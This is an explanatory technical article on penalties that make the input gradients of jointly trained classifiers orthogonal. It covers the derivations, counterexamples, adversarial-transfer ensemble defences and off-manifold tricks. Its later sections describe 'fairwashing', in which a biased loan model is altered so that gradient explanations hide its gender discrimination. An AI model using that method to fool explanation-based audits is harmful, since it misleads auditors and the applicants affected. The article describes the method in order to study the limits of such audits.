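# Whether orthogonal input gradients yield semantically different features

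## What is the penalty on aligned input gradients meant to achieve?

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that learns from labelled examples to assign a label such as "bird" to a photograph. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the labels, but it does not specify which property of the photographs the network must use, and often more than one would work. Photographs of birds often have sky in the background, so in ImageNet-9, a collection of labelled photographs, a bird's shape and a blue background both predict the label. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) opens with this example. A network that learned to detect only blue backgrounds would score well on such photographs but fail to recognise a bird in a hedge.

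*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), calls a learning problem underspecified when several features would each allow perfect accuracy on the training set. Ordinary training tends to settle on the simplest of these features, which is called the simplicity bias. Teney and colleagues use a measure of simplicity from Shah and colleagues, who count the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes as well as possible by that feature alone. The fewer the pieces, the simpler the feature. Retraining from different random weights does little to change this bias, because the new network usually ends up with the same feature.

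The bias is harmless, or even helpful, when the test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs. It is harmful on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which comes from a different distribution and may lack the blue sky. More photographs of the same kind would not show which task is intended, because the labels fit a task of recognising backgrounds just as well.

Penalising alignment between the input gradients of networks trained together is meant to push them towards different features while keeping each accurate on the training data. Three groups used this penalty for different purposes. Teney and colleagues wanted a varied collection of models from which someone with extra knowledge, such as a few labelled examples from the new setting, could later pick one. In *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019) wanted an ensemble, a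 group of models that predict jointly, whose members would not all fail together when the data drift. In *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification*, Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2018) hoped to offer human experts several simple rules instead of one complicated rule.

### Gradients, natural data and nameable features

The input gradient of a model at an example x is the vector of partial derivatives of the model's output with respect to its input. For a greyscale photograph of 64 by 64 pixels, it has 4,096 entries, each measuring how fast the output changes as one pixel brightens and the others stay fixed. The gradient points in the direction of input change that raises the output fastest. In a two-class problem, the output is usually the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the predicted probability of the class.

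Most points in that 4,096-dimensional space look like television static. The data manifold is the small, roughly low-dimensional part of the space where natural data lie. Shifting a bird slightly to the left or dimming the light moves a photograph along the manifold. Changing a single pixel moves it in an off-manifold direction, meaning one in which natural data do not vary.

A semantic feature is a property of the input that a person could name and vary on its own, such as a bird's shape or the background. The goal can then be defined without mentioning gradients. Two models use semantically different features when changing some nameable property changes one model's output but not the other's. For example, repainting the sky grey while leaving the bird unchanged might affect only one model's output. Mucsányi and colleagues describe a similar check for a single model, using keyboards, which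 nearly always appear with monitors in photographs. If the score for "keyboard" stays high after someone removes the keyboard from the picture, the model has been relying on the monitor.

Such an intervention requires a list of properties and a way to alter each one separately, and neither is usually available during training. The gradient penalty is a substitute that doesn't require such a list.

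### From local independence to a right angle

Ross and colleagues begin with two models, f and g, and a small neighbourhood of an example x: all the points of the data manifold that lie within a distance ε of x. Let x′ be the point in this neighbourhood at which g is greatest. The two models are locally independent at x if

f(x′) = f(x)

for every sufficiently small ε. Moving the input so as to raise g as much as possible leaves f where it was. The expected squared violation, E[(f(x′) − f(x))²], then measures how far two models are from this condition.

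Finding x′ exactly would take a search around every example at every training step, which is expensive. Two approximations remove the search. For very small ε, a smooth function rises fastest along its own gradient, so

x′ ≈ x + ε∇g(x).

(A point at distance exactly ε would need the gradient scaled to length one, but the scaling has no bearing on when the violation is zero.) A first-order Taylor expansion of f, which replaces f near x by its tangent, then gives

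f(x + ε∇g(x)) = f(x) + ε ∇f(x)·∇g(x) + terms of order ε².

Subtracting f(x) leaves ε ∇f(x)·∇g(x). To first order, the violation is therefore zero exactly when the two input gradients are orthogonal.

The step from x′ to x + ε∇g(x) drops the requirement that the point lie on the data manifold and lets it lie anywhere in the ball around x. This may make little difference for a table of a dozen standardised measurements. But Ross and colleagues call the assumption behind this step significant, and they name image data as a case where it does not hold even approximately.

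The dot product also depends on how long the gradients are, and the authors found it helpful in practice to remove that dependence. They divide by both lengths, which gives the cosine of the angle between the gradients, and square it so that both signs count alike. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The complete loss for an ensemble of models f₁, f₂ and so on is

Σᵢ E[−log p(y | fᵢ(x))] + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ E[cos²(∇fᵢ(x), ∇fⱼ(x))].

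The left-hand sum is the usual classification loss, which keeps every model accurate. The right-hand sum is the orthogonality penalty over all pairs of models, and λ sets its strength. Since the penalty does not involve the labels, it can in principle reach zero without loss of accuracy, if the data allow all the models to be accurate with mutually orthogonal gradients. An input with D entries allows at most D such models.

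A second derivation reaches the same cosine by way of statistics and explains the word "independence". Add to x a small random perturbation δ, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same variance σ² in every direction and no correlation between directions. By the Taylor expansion the outputs change by about ∇f(x)·δ and ∇g(x)·δ. Each change is a weighted sum of Gaussian variables and so is itself Gaussian. Their covariance is σ²∇f(x)·∇g(x), and dividing by the two standard deviations, σ‖∇f(x)‖ and σ‖∇g(x)‖, leaves a correlation equal to cos(∇f(x), ∇g(x)). For two jointly Gaussian variables the mutual information, the amount that knowledge of one reveals about the other, depends on the correlation alone:

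I = −½ ln(1 − cos²(∇f(x), ∇g(x))).

The mutual information is zero when the gradients are at a right angle, because uncorrelated jointly Gaussian variables are independent. It is about 0.35 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) at 45 degrees, and it grows without limit as the gradients line up.

This independence covers only how the two classifiers respond to tiny random noise around a given photograph. Across the dataset, their outputs are still strongly dependent, because two accurate classifiers agree on nearly every training photograph. In their 2018 paper, Ross and colleagues distinguished this local independence from global independence, where the two models' outputs would be independent over the whole input space. They chose the local version partly because global independence changes with the shape of that space.

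The result also assumes that the noise is equally strong in all directions. With noise of some other covariance Σ, the covariance of the two responses would be ∇f(x)ᵀΣ∇g(x), which can be nonzero even when the gradients are orthogonal. Orthogonality also depends on the units of the inputs. For inputs a and b, the functions a + b and a − b have orthogonal gradients, (1, 1) and (1, −1). If b is recorded in units a tenth as large, the gradients become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), with a cosine of 0.98. The functions and the features they use have not changed, but the penalty rises from zero to nearly the maximum. Ross and colleagues note this sensitivity to scaling and advise standardising the variables first. That is sensible for laboratory measurements, but it leaves open which scale is right for pixels.

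### The unsquared variant

Teney and colleagues developed a similar penalty and came across this work only after writing their paper. Their dot-product penalty adds λ ∇g₁·∇g₂ to the loss for each pair of models and each training example. Each gradient is that of the model's highest predicted score with respect to the classifier's input, which may be raw pixels or the output of a pretrained network. They don't square the dot product or divide it by the gradients' lengths, so the two losses reward different things.

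| Gradients of the two models | Squared cosine | Dot product | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction, length 1 each | 1 | 1 | unbounded |
| 45 degrees apart, length 1 each | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Right angle, any length | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opposite directions, length 1 each | 1 | −1 | unbounded |
| Same direction, length 0.1 each | 1 | 0.01 | unbounded |

For gradients of a given length, the dot product is lowest when they point in opposite directions. Two models with opposite gradients respond to exactly the same small change, one upwards and the other downwards, and by the measure of Ross and colleagues they are as dependent as two models can be. The classification loss works against this outcome, since both models must still get the training examples right, but the penalty itself pushes towards it. In a large collection of models, the penalty is also the same for some very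 different arrangements of gradients. If all gradients have length one, the sum of the pairwise dot products depends only on the length of their vector sum. Sixty-four gradients that spread evenly in all directions and cancel out therefore receive the same penalty as thirty-two that point one way and thirty-two that point the opposite way.

The last row of the table shows another way to lower the penalty. If two models' gradients point in the same direction, making both ten times shorter cuts the penalty a hundredfold, though the models still respond to the same feature. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty can shorten gradients as a side effect. Penalties on gradient length alone are an established way to improve generalisation, so a gain in accuracy under the dot-product penalty need not come from diversity. Teney and colleagues therefore tested such penalties for comparison,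 and concluded that shorter gradients explained only part of the benefit. They also tried cosine distances and report that these worked no better than the dot product.

### Why gradients and not something else

The penalty compares input gradients because all the models receive the same input, and the gradient depends only on the function a network computes, whatever its architecture. Pushing the networks' weights apart would not guarantee different functions. Swapping hidden units along with their weights, or rescaling one layer's weights and compensating in the next, can change the weights a lot without changing what the network computes. Internal activations are also hard to compare, as Teney and colleagues point out, because each network has its own internal space, so there is no reason to compare the fifth channel of one with the fifth channel of another.

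The penalty is meant to make the models extrapolate differently, which matters for OOD data, while letting them agree on the training examples. Older ensemble methods instead make the models predict differently on the training examples themselves. Ross and colleagues object that this trades directly against accuracy, because a model can differ from an accurate one on a labelled example only by doing worse. A model's gradient at an example, however, can change while its output there stays the same. Teney and colleagues make the argument with another Taylor expansion. Near a training example h₀, a model's prediction at h is roughly g(h₀) + (h − h₀)·∇g(h₀). Training gives the first term the same value for all models, and the penalty makes the second term differ, so predictions should diverge with distance from the training data. The penalty requires computing a second derivative at each training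 step, and in the experiments of Ross and colleagues training took about one and a half times as long as it did without the penalty.

### From a right angle to a meaning

All this supports an inference from orthogonal gradients to different features, and from different features to different meanings. Mucsányi and colleagues illustrate the intuition with image regions. If one model's gradient is concentrated on the background, a second gradient orthogonal to it should be concentrated on the foreground. Such a gradient would satisfy the penalty, but so would one that also lies on the background and only weights its pixels differently.

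The derivation leaves several gaps in the inference from orthogonal gradients to semantically different features. It concerns infinitesimal changes around training examples, whereas repainting a sky changes thousands of pixels at once by large amounts. It also gives every direction in pixel space equal weight, although natural photographs vary along comparatively few of them, so the models might differ only on inputs unlike any natural photograph. Finally, Ross and colleagues warned in their 2018 paper that models could divide an image between them by taking alternate pixels, which would make their gradients orthogonal even though their features were of the same kind.

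Even models that rely on different patterns may rely on patterns that have no name, or on mixtures of bird and sky. When a reviewer raised the possibility of such mixtures, Teney and colleagues replied that "no semantically or causally-meaningful disentanglement can be guaranteed". Ross and colleagues had imagined a set of image models in which one responds only to the object and the others to its surroundings, but they added that in practice this might be possible only in a learned representation of the image.

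## How far from a training example does orthogonality constrain two models?

The orthogonality penalty constrains only gradients, so it doesn't set a minimum distance over which two models must keep responding differently. Ross and colleagues started from a definition that included a distance, the radius ε of the neighbourhood around x. For small ε, the squared violation is roughly ε²(∇f(x)·∇g(x))², so ε contributes only a constant factor, which the penalty's strength λ can absorb. The definition also applied to every point in the input space, while training evaluates gradients only at the examples in the dataset.

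### Nearly identical functions with orthogonal gradients

An example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, shows how much freedom this leaves. For a small positive number a, let

f(x) = x₁

g(x) = x₁ − a sin(x₁/a) + a sin(x₂/a).

Suppose the training points form a square grid with spacing 2πa, so that both coordinates of every point are whole multiples of 2πa. The gradients are

∇f(x) = (1, 0)

∇g(x) = (1 − cos(x₁/a), cos(x₂/a)).

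At a grid point both cosines equal 1, so ∇g = (0, 1), which is orthogonal to ∇f. The penalty is therefore zero at every training point. Both sines are also zero there, so f and g give the same outputs on the training data. Elsewhere they differ by a sin(x₁/a) − a sin(x₂/a), which is at most 2a in absolute value.

With a = 0.005, the grid spacing is about 0.031 and the unit square holds 1,024 training points. The functions never differ by more than 0.01. If each model assigns a point to one class when its output exceeds 0.5, they can disagree only in a strip 0.02 wide around x₁ = 0.5. In practice, both models use x₁, and g depends on x₂ only through a ripple 0.005 high.

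Moving from a training point along x₁ raises f immediately but hardly changes g at first. By the next grid point, both functions have risen by 0.031. The original violation would have detected this at a radius of one grid spacing. Within that radius, g is highest at a point almost directly along x₁ from the training point, and moving there raises f by 0.030, nearly as much as any move of that length could.

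Measuring the squared cosine on held-out data would also reveal this, because it averages about 0.57 at random points in the square. The example shows what the penalty permits, but trained networks don't necessarily behave this way. On three small benchmark datasets (ionosphere, sonar and SPECTF), Ross and colleagues found correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 between the held-out errors of their penalised models, compared with 0.9 for ordinary retraining. Correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 are too low for near-copies, which would make nearly the same errors.

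### What a limit on curvature adds

The function g needs large second derivatives to turn so sharply between training points. They are sin(x₁/a)/a and −sin(x₂/a)/a, which reach 1/a in size, or 200 when a = 0.005. A strict enough limit on curvature would rule this function out, but the limit has to hold between the training points. At the grid points, the second derivatives are zero and the gradient has length one, so measuring them only there would show nothing unusual.

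A model is β-smooth if its gradients at any two points differ by at most β times the distance between the points. Taylor's theorem then limits the error of the straight-line approximation:

|f(x + δ) − f(x) − ∇f(x)·δ| ≤ (β/2)‖δ‖².

Suppose f and g are both β-smooth and have orthogonal gradients at x. Now move a distance r in the direction of ∇g(x). The first-order term for f is zero, so f changes by at most βr²/2, while g rises by at least ‖∇g(x)‖r − βr²/2. This guarantees that g changes more than f only for

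r < ‖∇g(x)‖/β.

If we require f to change by at most a tenth as much as g, the guaranteed radius shrinks to about 0.18‖∇g(x)‖/β. In the sinusoid example, ‖∇g(x)‖/β equals a, which is less than a sixth of the distance to the next training point.

Smoothness also limits how similar the two models can be. If both gradients at x have length L, then f − g has a gradient of length √2L. The same Taylor bound implies that f and g differ by at least L²/(2β) somewhere within a distance of 0.71L/β from x. With L = 1, this guaranteed difference is 0.5 for β = 1 but only 0.0025 for β = 200. Even the larger difference may occur in an off-manifold direction, which no natural input would reveal.

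Many networks have no finite β. A network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, is piecewise linear. Its gradient is constant within each piece and can jump at the borders. If two ReLU networks have orthogonal gradients at an example, the gradients stay orthogonal as the input moves away from it until the input crosses a border in either network. After that, orthogonality is no longer guaranteed.

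Ross and colleagues nevertheless found that their penalty worked well with ReLU and softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU, but behaved inconsistently with sigmoid and tanh units. They suggested that this may be because the units extrapolate differently. ReLU and softplus are roughly linear for large inputs, so a difference in slope can persist far from the data, whereas sigmoid and tanh units level off and their slopes approach zero. In synthetic examples, softplus behaved more consistently than ReLU, perhaps because it has derivatives of every order.

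### Ensembles trained to resist attacks

Experiments with adversarial examples directly test whether networks with misaligned gradients respond differently at a given distance from an example. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. The alterations are typically too small for a person to notice, so these experiments do not test for semantic features.

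An input alteration made to fool one network often fools another, which researchers call transfer. A black-box attacker, who can't see the target's weights, can exploit this by preparing the alteration on a substitute network. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, reasoned that transfer should be rarer when the loss gradients of an ensemble's members point in different directions. (A loss gradient shows which input changes increase a model's error.) Their penalty uses the unsquared cosine between gradients, so it favors opposed gradients most. They also trained on noisy copies of the images to get low alignment in a region around natural images. They replaced ReLU with leaky ReLU, whose slope is never zero, because the many zeros in ReLU gradients blocked the penalty's training signal.

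They tested ensembles of five ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. When attackers could change each pixel by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, the most successful of five black-box attacks reduced accuracy to 8.6% for an ordinary ensemble and 50.0% for a penalised one. At 0.09, the figures were 3.2% and 11.7%, so most of the penalty's protection was gone at three times the distance. The penalty also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about five percentage points.

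Yang and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, explained why misaligned gradients are not enough. They pointed out that two decision boundaries can run arbitrarily close together and still be orthogonal almost everywhere, if they are jagged enough. They then proved an upper bound on transfer for β-smooth models F and G:

Pr(transfer) ≤ (ξ_F + ξ_G) / (ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²).

Here, an attack transfers if both models classify the original input correctly and the altered one wrongly. The attack moves the input by at most ε, ξ_F and ξ_G are the models' average losses on unaltered data, and B is an upper limit on the length of their loss gradients. ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either model gives to a wrong label on natural data. The bound holds only when the denominator is positive. In the proof, no single direction can align fully with two gradients that point in different directions,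 so the attack makes slower progress against at least one model. The βε² term accounts for curvature, which could make up the difference.

S is the largest cosine between the two loss gradients anywhere in the input space. A penalty that reaches zero at the training points does not limit S. In the sinusoid example, ∇g is (2, 0) at the point (πa, πa/2), parallel to ∇f, so the cosine there is 1. Even orthogonality everywhere would lower the bound only slightly, because the factor in brackets is 2 for parallel gradients and 1.71 for orthogonal ones. Yang and colleagues also proved a lower bound, under which smooth models with similar gradients must share some vulnerabilities. As β shrinks, the two bounds get closer, and the angle between the gradients becomes a better guide to transfer.

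Their training method, also called TRS, penalises the absolute cosine and the largest gradient length that a short search finds near each example. Gradient length stands in for curvature, which is hard to penalise directly. To separate the effects, they also trained some ensembles with the cosine penalty alone and others with the cosine penalty plus a penalty on gradient length at the example itself. The attackers in these tests knew the ensemble's weights. A one-step attack uses the gradient at the original image once, while a 50-step attack recalculates it after each small move. The entries below are the percentages of test images that the ensembles still classified correctly.

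| Training penalty | CIFAR-10, one step, size 0.02 | CIFAR-10, 50 steps, size 0.02 | CIFAR-10, 50 steps, size 0.01 | MNIST digits, 50 steps, size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute cosine only | 56.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cosine and gradient length at the example | 35.8 | 0.5 | 15.7 | 73.4 |
| TRS: cosine and gradient length nearby | 44.2 | 15.1 | 50.5 | 93.0 |
| Loss of Kariyappa and Qureshi | 19.2 | 0.6 | 8.3 | 4.1 |

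On CIFAR-10, the cosine penalty alone did better than TRS against the one-step attack but gave no protection against a 50-step attack of the same total size. One would expect this if the penalty had changed the gradients at the images but not much around them. The improvement under TRS is harder to attribute to diversity, because TRS also shortens the gradients, which makes each network more resistant on its own. In their ablations, Yang and colleagues found that the smoothness term contributed slightly more than the cosine term, though both mattered.

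In ensembles trained with Kariyappa and Qureshi's loss, alterations that fooled one model often fooled the others, and the decision boundaries around test images were very jagged. In black-box tests on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, such an ensemble's accuracy fell from 96.8% at a perturbation size of 0.1 to 29.1% at 0.2 and 4.6% at 0.3. The TRS ensemble still had 95.5% accuracy at 0.3.

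### Later tests of gradient-diversity defences

Some evidence favours the simpler approach. *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports a correlation between an ensemble's robustness and a measure of how far its gradients diverge. But *DVERGE* (2020), which proposes a rival defence, retested Kariyappa and Qureshi's method and found that it gave little resistance to attack. The accuracy of three-network ensembles fell from 88.3% on unaltered images to 9.3% under the weakest attack. Eight-network ensembles did better, with accuracy falling from 92.4% to 38.8%, but stronger attacks soon brought them close to zero as well.

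Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) showed in *MORA* that the standard attacks were unreliable tests of ensemble defences and had considerably overestimated their robustness. The robustness percentages measured with these attacks are therefore best read as upper limits. *CARE* (2024), an evaluation of ensemble defences in security applications, also found that attackers who adapt to a simple ensemble defence can easily defeat it, though the evaluation did not single out gradient penalties.

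*LOTOS* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2024) avoids the dependence on training points by constraining the networks' weights. Each convolutional or fully connected layer applies a matrix to its input, and the matrix's top singular vector v is the input direction it stretches most. During training, *LOTOS* feeds v from a layer of one network to the corresponding layer of another and penalises the second layer if its output is longer than a set allowance. If the second layer's matrix A satisfies Av = 0, then A(x + tv) = Ax for every input x and every distance t, so changes along v never affect that layer's output.

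This guarantee covers a single layer, and later layers can still combine the remaining directions in similar ways. Teney and colleagues observed that each network has its own internal space, so it is also unclear what the comparison means in deeper layers. But the first layers share a space because all the networks receive the same image. Constraining only those layers reduced transfer about as much as constraining all the convolutional layers.

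In the same experiments, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues made models smoother by limiting each layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a change in its input. Tighter limits made individual ResNet-18 networks more robust but increased transfer between them. The researchers conjecture that models with less freedom end up with more similar decision boundaries. TRS may have the same problem because it also limits slope, as a substitute for limiting curvature.

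In black-box tests on CIFAR-10 with three ResNet-18 networks, an ordinary ensemble had 30.3% accuracy and TRS had 30.8%. TRS ran with default settings, so its poor result may partly reflect a lack of tuning. Limiting the layers alone gave 35.2%. Adding the LOTOS penalty, which encourages orthogonality between layers, raised accuracy by only about one point, to 36.3%, and combining LOTOS with TRS gave 41.5%. The penalty helped much more in a separate test with nine networks, where accuracy was 27.5% with the limits alone and 45.1% with LOTOS.

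## Can two models have orthogonal gradients and still agree on every real input?

They can, and they don't need the sharp curvature of the sinusoid example. Suppose every input has two entries, which are equal in all natural data, so that the data lie on the line x₁ = x₂. Let

f(x) = x₁

g(x) = x₂.

The gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1) at every point of the plane, so the orthogonality penalty is zero on any dataset. However, f and g differ only when x₁ and x₂ differ, which never happens in natural data, so they agree on every real input. Both functions are linear, so limiting curvature would not rule them out.

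Real data rarely fit a line exactly. Let x₁ = s + e₁ and x₂ = s + e₂, where s is a shared signal with variance 1, and e₁ and e₂ are independent noise with standard deviation ε. The covariance of the two outputs is the variance of s, which is 1, and each output has variance 1 + ε². Their correlation is therefore

1/(1 + ε²).

The correlation between the two models' outputs is 0.99 when the noise is a tenth as large as the signal. If the signal and noise are Gaussian and each model chooses a class by the sign of its output, the two disagree on about 4.5% of inputs, mostly borderline cases. The correlation falls to 0.5 only when the noise is as large as the signal.

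The earlier independence result assumed equally strong noise in every direction, so this does not contradict it. These data vary a lot along the line and little across it, so ∇fᵀΣ∇g, where Σ is their covariance, equals 1 instead of 0.

Averaging over many pixels makes the models agree even more closely. Suppose all 4,096 pixels of a photograph show the same brightness s plus independent noise, as a clear sky roughly does. One model averages every other pixel and the second averages the rest, an arrangement that Ross and colleagues warned about in 2018. No pixel affects both models, so their gradients are orthogonal. But both models measure the brightness of the sky, so even if the noise in each pixel varies as much as s does, their outputs correlate at 1/(1 + 1/2048), or 0.9995.

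In tabular data, x₁ and x₂ may be separately named measurements, such as creatinine and blood urea nitrogen, which both rise in the blood when the kidneys fail. In hospital records, Ross and colleagues found that penalised models divided such overlapping measurements between them. Whether those models use different semantic features depends on whether we define a feature by the laboratory test or by the illness.

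### The two parts of a gradient

At any point on the data manifold, a gradient is the sum of an on-manifold part t, which points along the manifold, and an off-manifold part n at right angles to it. The dot product of two gradients is then

∇f·∇g = t_f·t_g + n_f·n_g.

Only the first term compares how the models respond to small natural changes, but the penalty depends on the sum. In the line example, the gradient (1, 0) splits into an on-manifold part (½, ½) and an off-manifold part (½, −½), while (0, 1) splits into (½, ½) and (−½, ½). The on-manifold parts are identical and have a dot product of ½, but the off-manifold parts are opposite and contribute −½, so the total is zero.

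Two models with the same on-manifold part t have orthogonal gradients whenever n_f·n_g = −‖t‖², which requires only one off-manifold dimension. For M models with gradients of equal length, M − 1 off-manifold dimensions are enough, and each gradient must be at least √M times as long as t, or about 1.41 times for two models. If natural photographs varied along only 50 of 4,096 directions at a given point, the other 4,046 would allow 4,047 models to have orthogonal gradients and identical responses to every small natural change. Their gradients would have to be about 64 times as long as t.

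The unsquared penalties have a further problem. Consider

f(x) = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + c(x₁ − x₂)

g(x) = (x₁ + x₂)/2 − c(x₁ − x₂).

These functions agree on the line for every value of c, and c = ½ gives the original pair. The dot product of their gradients is ½ − 2c², which is −49.5 at c = 5 and keeps falling as c grows. The classification loss does not penalise opposed gradients here, because changing c does not change either function's output on the training data. The unsquared cosine also falls as c grows, towards −1. The squared cosine is lowest at c = ½, so minimising it at least does not make the off-manifold parts grow without limit.

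Ross and colleagues acknowledged in an appendix that when the data occupy far fewer dimensions than the input space, models can learn boundaries that are locally orthogonal but "functionally equivalent over the dimensions which matter". To illustrate this, they used a random neural network to generate synthetic data on a curved two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space. With the plain penalty, the decision boundaries of two classifiers differed only slightly when drawn in the surface's own two coordinates. The boundaries became very different when they applied the penalty only to the on-manifold parts of the gradients, so the data allowed two distinct solutions. This is a single illustration without measurements, but it involves trained networks.

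Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, stated the problem more generally: models could satisfy the penalty but defeat its purpose by making identical predictions on every natural input, because their decision boundaries coincide on the manifold. They also noted that the number of independent models whose gradients lie along the manifold cannot exceed the manifold's dimension. A larger set of models with mutually orthogonal gradients must therefore use off-manifold directions.

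### Adding one function to every logit

Gradients can also change while a model's predictions stay the same on all inputs, natural or not. A classifier with several classes usually computes one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ).

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, considered adding the same function q(x) to every logit. This multiplies the softmax's numerator and denominator by exp(q(x)), so the probabilities do not change. But the gradient of each logit becomes ∇fᵢ + ∇q, where q can be any differentiable function.

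For example, a two-class model with logits x₁ and −x₁ has |x₁| as its larger logit, with gradient (1, 0) or (−1, 0). Adding x₂ − |x₁| to both logits gives a second model whose larger logit is x₂, with gradient (0, 1). The two models' top-logit gradients are therefore orthogonal wherever x₁ is not zero. The difference between the logits is 2x₁ in both models, so they give the same probabilities at every point of the plane. Restricting the gradients to the data manifold would not prevent this if x₂ varies independently along the manifold.

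*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG19, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet photographs. The altered network's heatmaps, which shade the image regions that most affect a score, were strongly distorted when calculated from the logits but did not change when calculated from the softmax probabilities.

Whether this trick defeats a penalty depends on which output the penalty differentiates:

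| Gradient used by the penalty | Where it appears | Does the shift change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds in a two-class problem | Ross and colleagues; the 2022 paper by Teney and colleagues | No |
| Classification loss | Kariyappa and Qureshi; *TRS* | No |
| Highest predicted score | The 2021 paper by Teney and colleagues | Yes if the score is a logit, no if it is a probability |

The log-odds are the difference between two logits, so the added function cancels. Using log-probabilities instead of logits would fix the remaining case in the same way. None of these choices helps with the line example, because an off-manifold change alters the gradients of the log-odds, the loss and the probabilities.

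Srinivas and Fleuret showed that adding a small, high-frequency sine wave to the loss can change its gradient a lot, as in the earlier sinusoid example. They also pointed out that the loss and its gradient are close to zero on examples that a model classifies with high confidence. On those examples, a little noise from training can dominate the gradient and therefore the angle that the penalty measures.

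### Retraining a network to change its gradients

The line example extends to curved manifolds. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved that any smooth function on a data manifold can be extended to the whole input space with any choice of derivatives in directions off the manifold. So any classifier has a counterpart with the same outputs on all natural data and a gradient close to almost any chosen target. If the manifold has d dimensions and the input space has D, the mean squared gap between the gradient and the target, after rescaling, is at most d/D. For a 50-dimensional manifold in a 4,096-dimensional input space, this bound is about 0.012.

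Anders and colleagues studied how a company could disguise a biased model. People often use gradients to explain a network's decisions, since a large entry suggests that the corresponding input matters. In their example, a bank scores loan applicants with weights of 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income, so the model discriminates heavily against women. The bank then adds a third input, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. The quantity 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant, so the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The gradient changes from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1000), which makes income and taxes look decisive.

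The same trick would defeat the orthogonality penalty. The cosine between these two gradients is only 0.04, and changing the multiplier from 1,000 to −20.5 makes them exactly orthogonal. The two models would then count as fully independent under the penalty, even though they discriminate by gender to the same degree and make the same decision about every applicant.

For image classifiers on CIFAR-10, MNIST and FashionMNIST, Anders and colleagues had to find the altered networks by training. They minimised a loss that combined the difference between the new network's outputs and the original's with the difference between the new network's gradient map and a target picture of the number 42. On a similarity index where 1 means identical, the new maps scored about 0.8 against the target. Accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent, and the mean squared difference between the output probabilities was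 around 0.001. The altered networks also produced such maps for test images not used in training.

Removing the estimated off-manifold part of the gradients made the maps of the original and altered networks look alike again. This suggests that the training had mainly changed that part, as the theory predicts. Heo and colleagues had already retrained networks in 2019 to give misleading explanations with little loss of accuracy. These results apply to every form of the penalty, since each uses gradients at points on or near the manifold.

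A related experiment altered the image instead of the network. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made barely visible changes to ImageNet photographs. A VGG-16 network's outputs stayed almost the same, but its gradient map came to resemble that of an unrelated photograph. In one case, a picture of a dog produced the map of a cat. The researchers traced this to the strong curvature of the surfaces on which the network's output is constant. This supports the earlier point that gradients can turn sharply between nearby inputs. It does not show that two models can agree on all natural data, because the experiment involved only one network at a time.

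### Would training find these solutions?

Such solutions exist, but training with the penalty may not find them. In most of the examples above, someone chose the functions by hand or trained a network towards a particular gradient map. The orthogonality penalty has no particular target, and models that use different semantic features can satisfy it too. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) similarly argues that a theorem about disguised bias limits what explanation-based audits can guarantee, but that such audits may still be useful in practice.

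Srinivas and Fleuret asked why the gradients of ordinary networks look so orderly if they could be almost anything. They hypothesised that a network's logits also form a rough model of how likely each image is within its class, and that the gradients are informative when this model is close to the truth. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Training networks to bring this model closer to the truth made their gradients better at identifying pixels that could be replaced without harming accuracy, and training that moved it further away had the opposite effect. Ordinary training may therefore favour informative gradients, though Srinivas and Fleuret could not explain why it would. They also did not test networks trained to have different gradients from one another.

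The pressure from the orthogonality penalty could matter a lot. Each step of gradient descent on a linear model's classification loss adds a multiple of some training input to its weights. If all the inputs lie on the line x₁ = x₂, only the orthogonality penalty changes the off-manifold part of the weights. Moving the on-manifold parts apart may also reduce the penalty, but any such move that makes predictions worse increases the classification loss, while off-manifold moves leave that loss unchanged. A second useful feature could also satisfy both losses, but the network would first have to learn it, and the simplicity bias makes that less likely.

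Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, does discourage off-manifold gradient components because they make the gradients longer. But with two models, the gradients need to be only 41% longer, and Ross and colleagues used a weight decay of just 0.0001 in their experiments on real data. Anders and colleagues also minimised a loss similar in form to the one used for diverse ensembles. Both losses combine a term that fixes the outputs on the training data with a term that changes the gradients. Ordinary gradient descent found the off-manifold solution in Anders and colleagues' experiments.

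The benchmark results of Ross and colleagues are mixed. On three of the datasets, the low error correlations reported earlier rule out near-copies. On a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, the average squared cosine was zero to the reported precision, but the models' held-out errors still correlated at 0.9. Each mushroom property is coded as a set of columns of zeros and ones that always sum to one, so the data have exact off-manifold directions, as in the bank example with the tax column. This may explain the high correlation, although the models were almost perfectly accurate, so there were few errors to compare.

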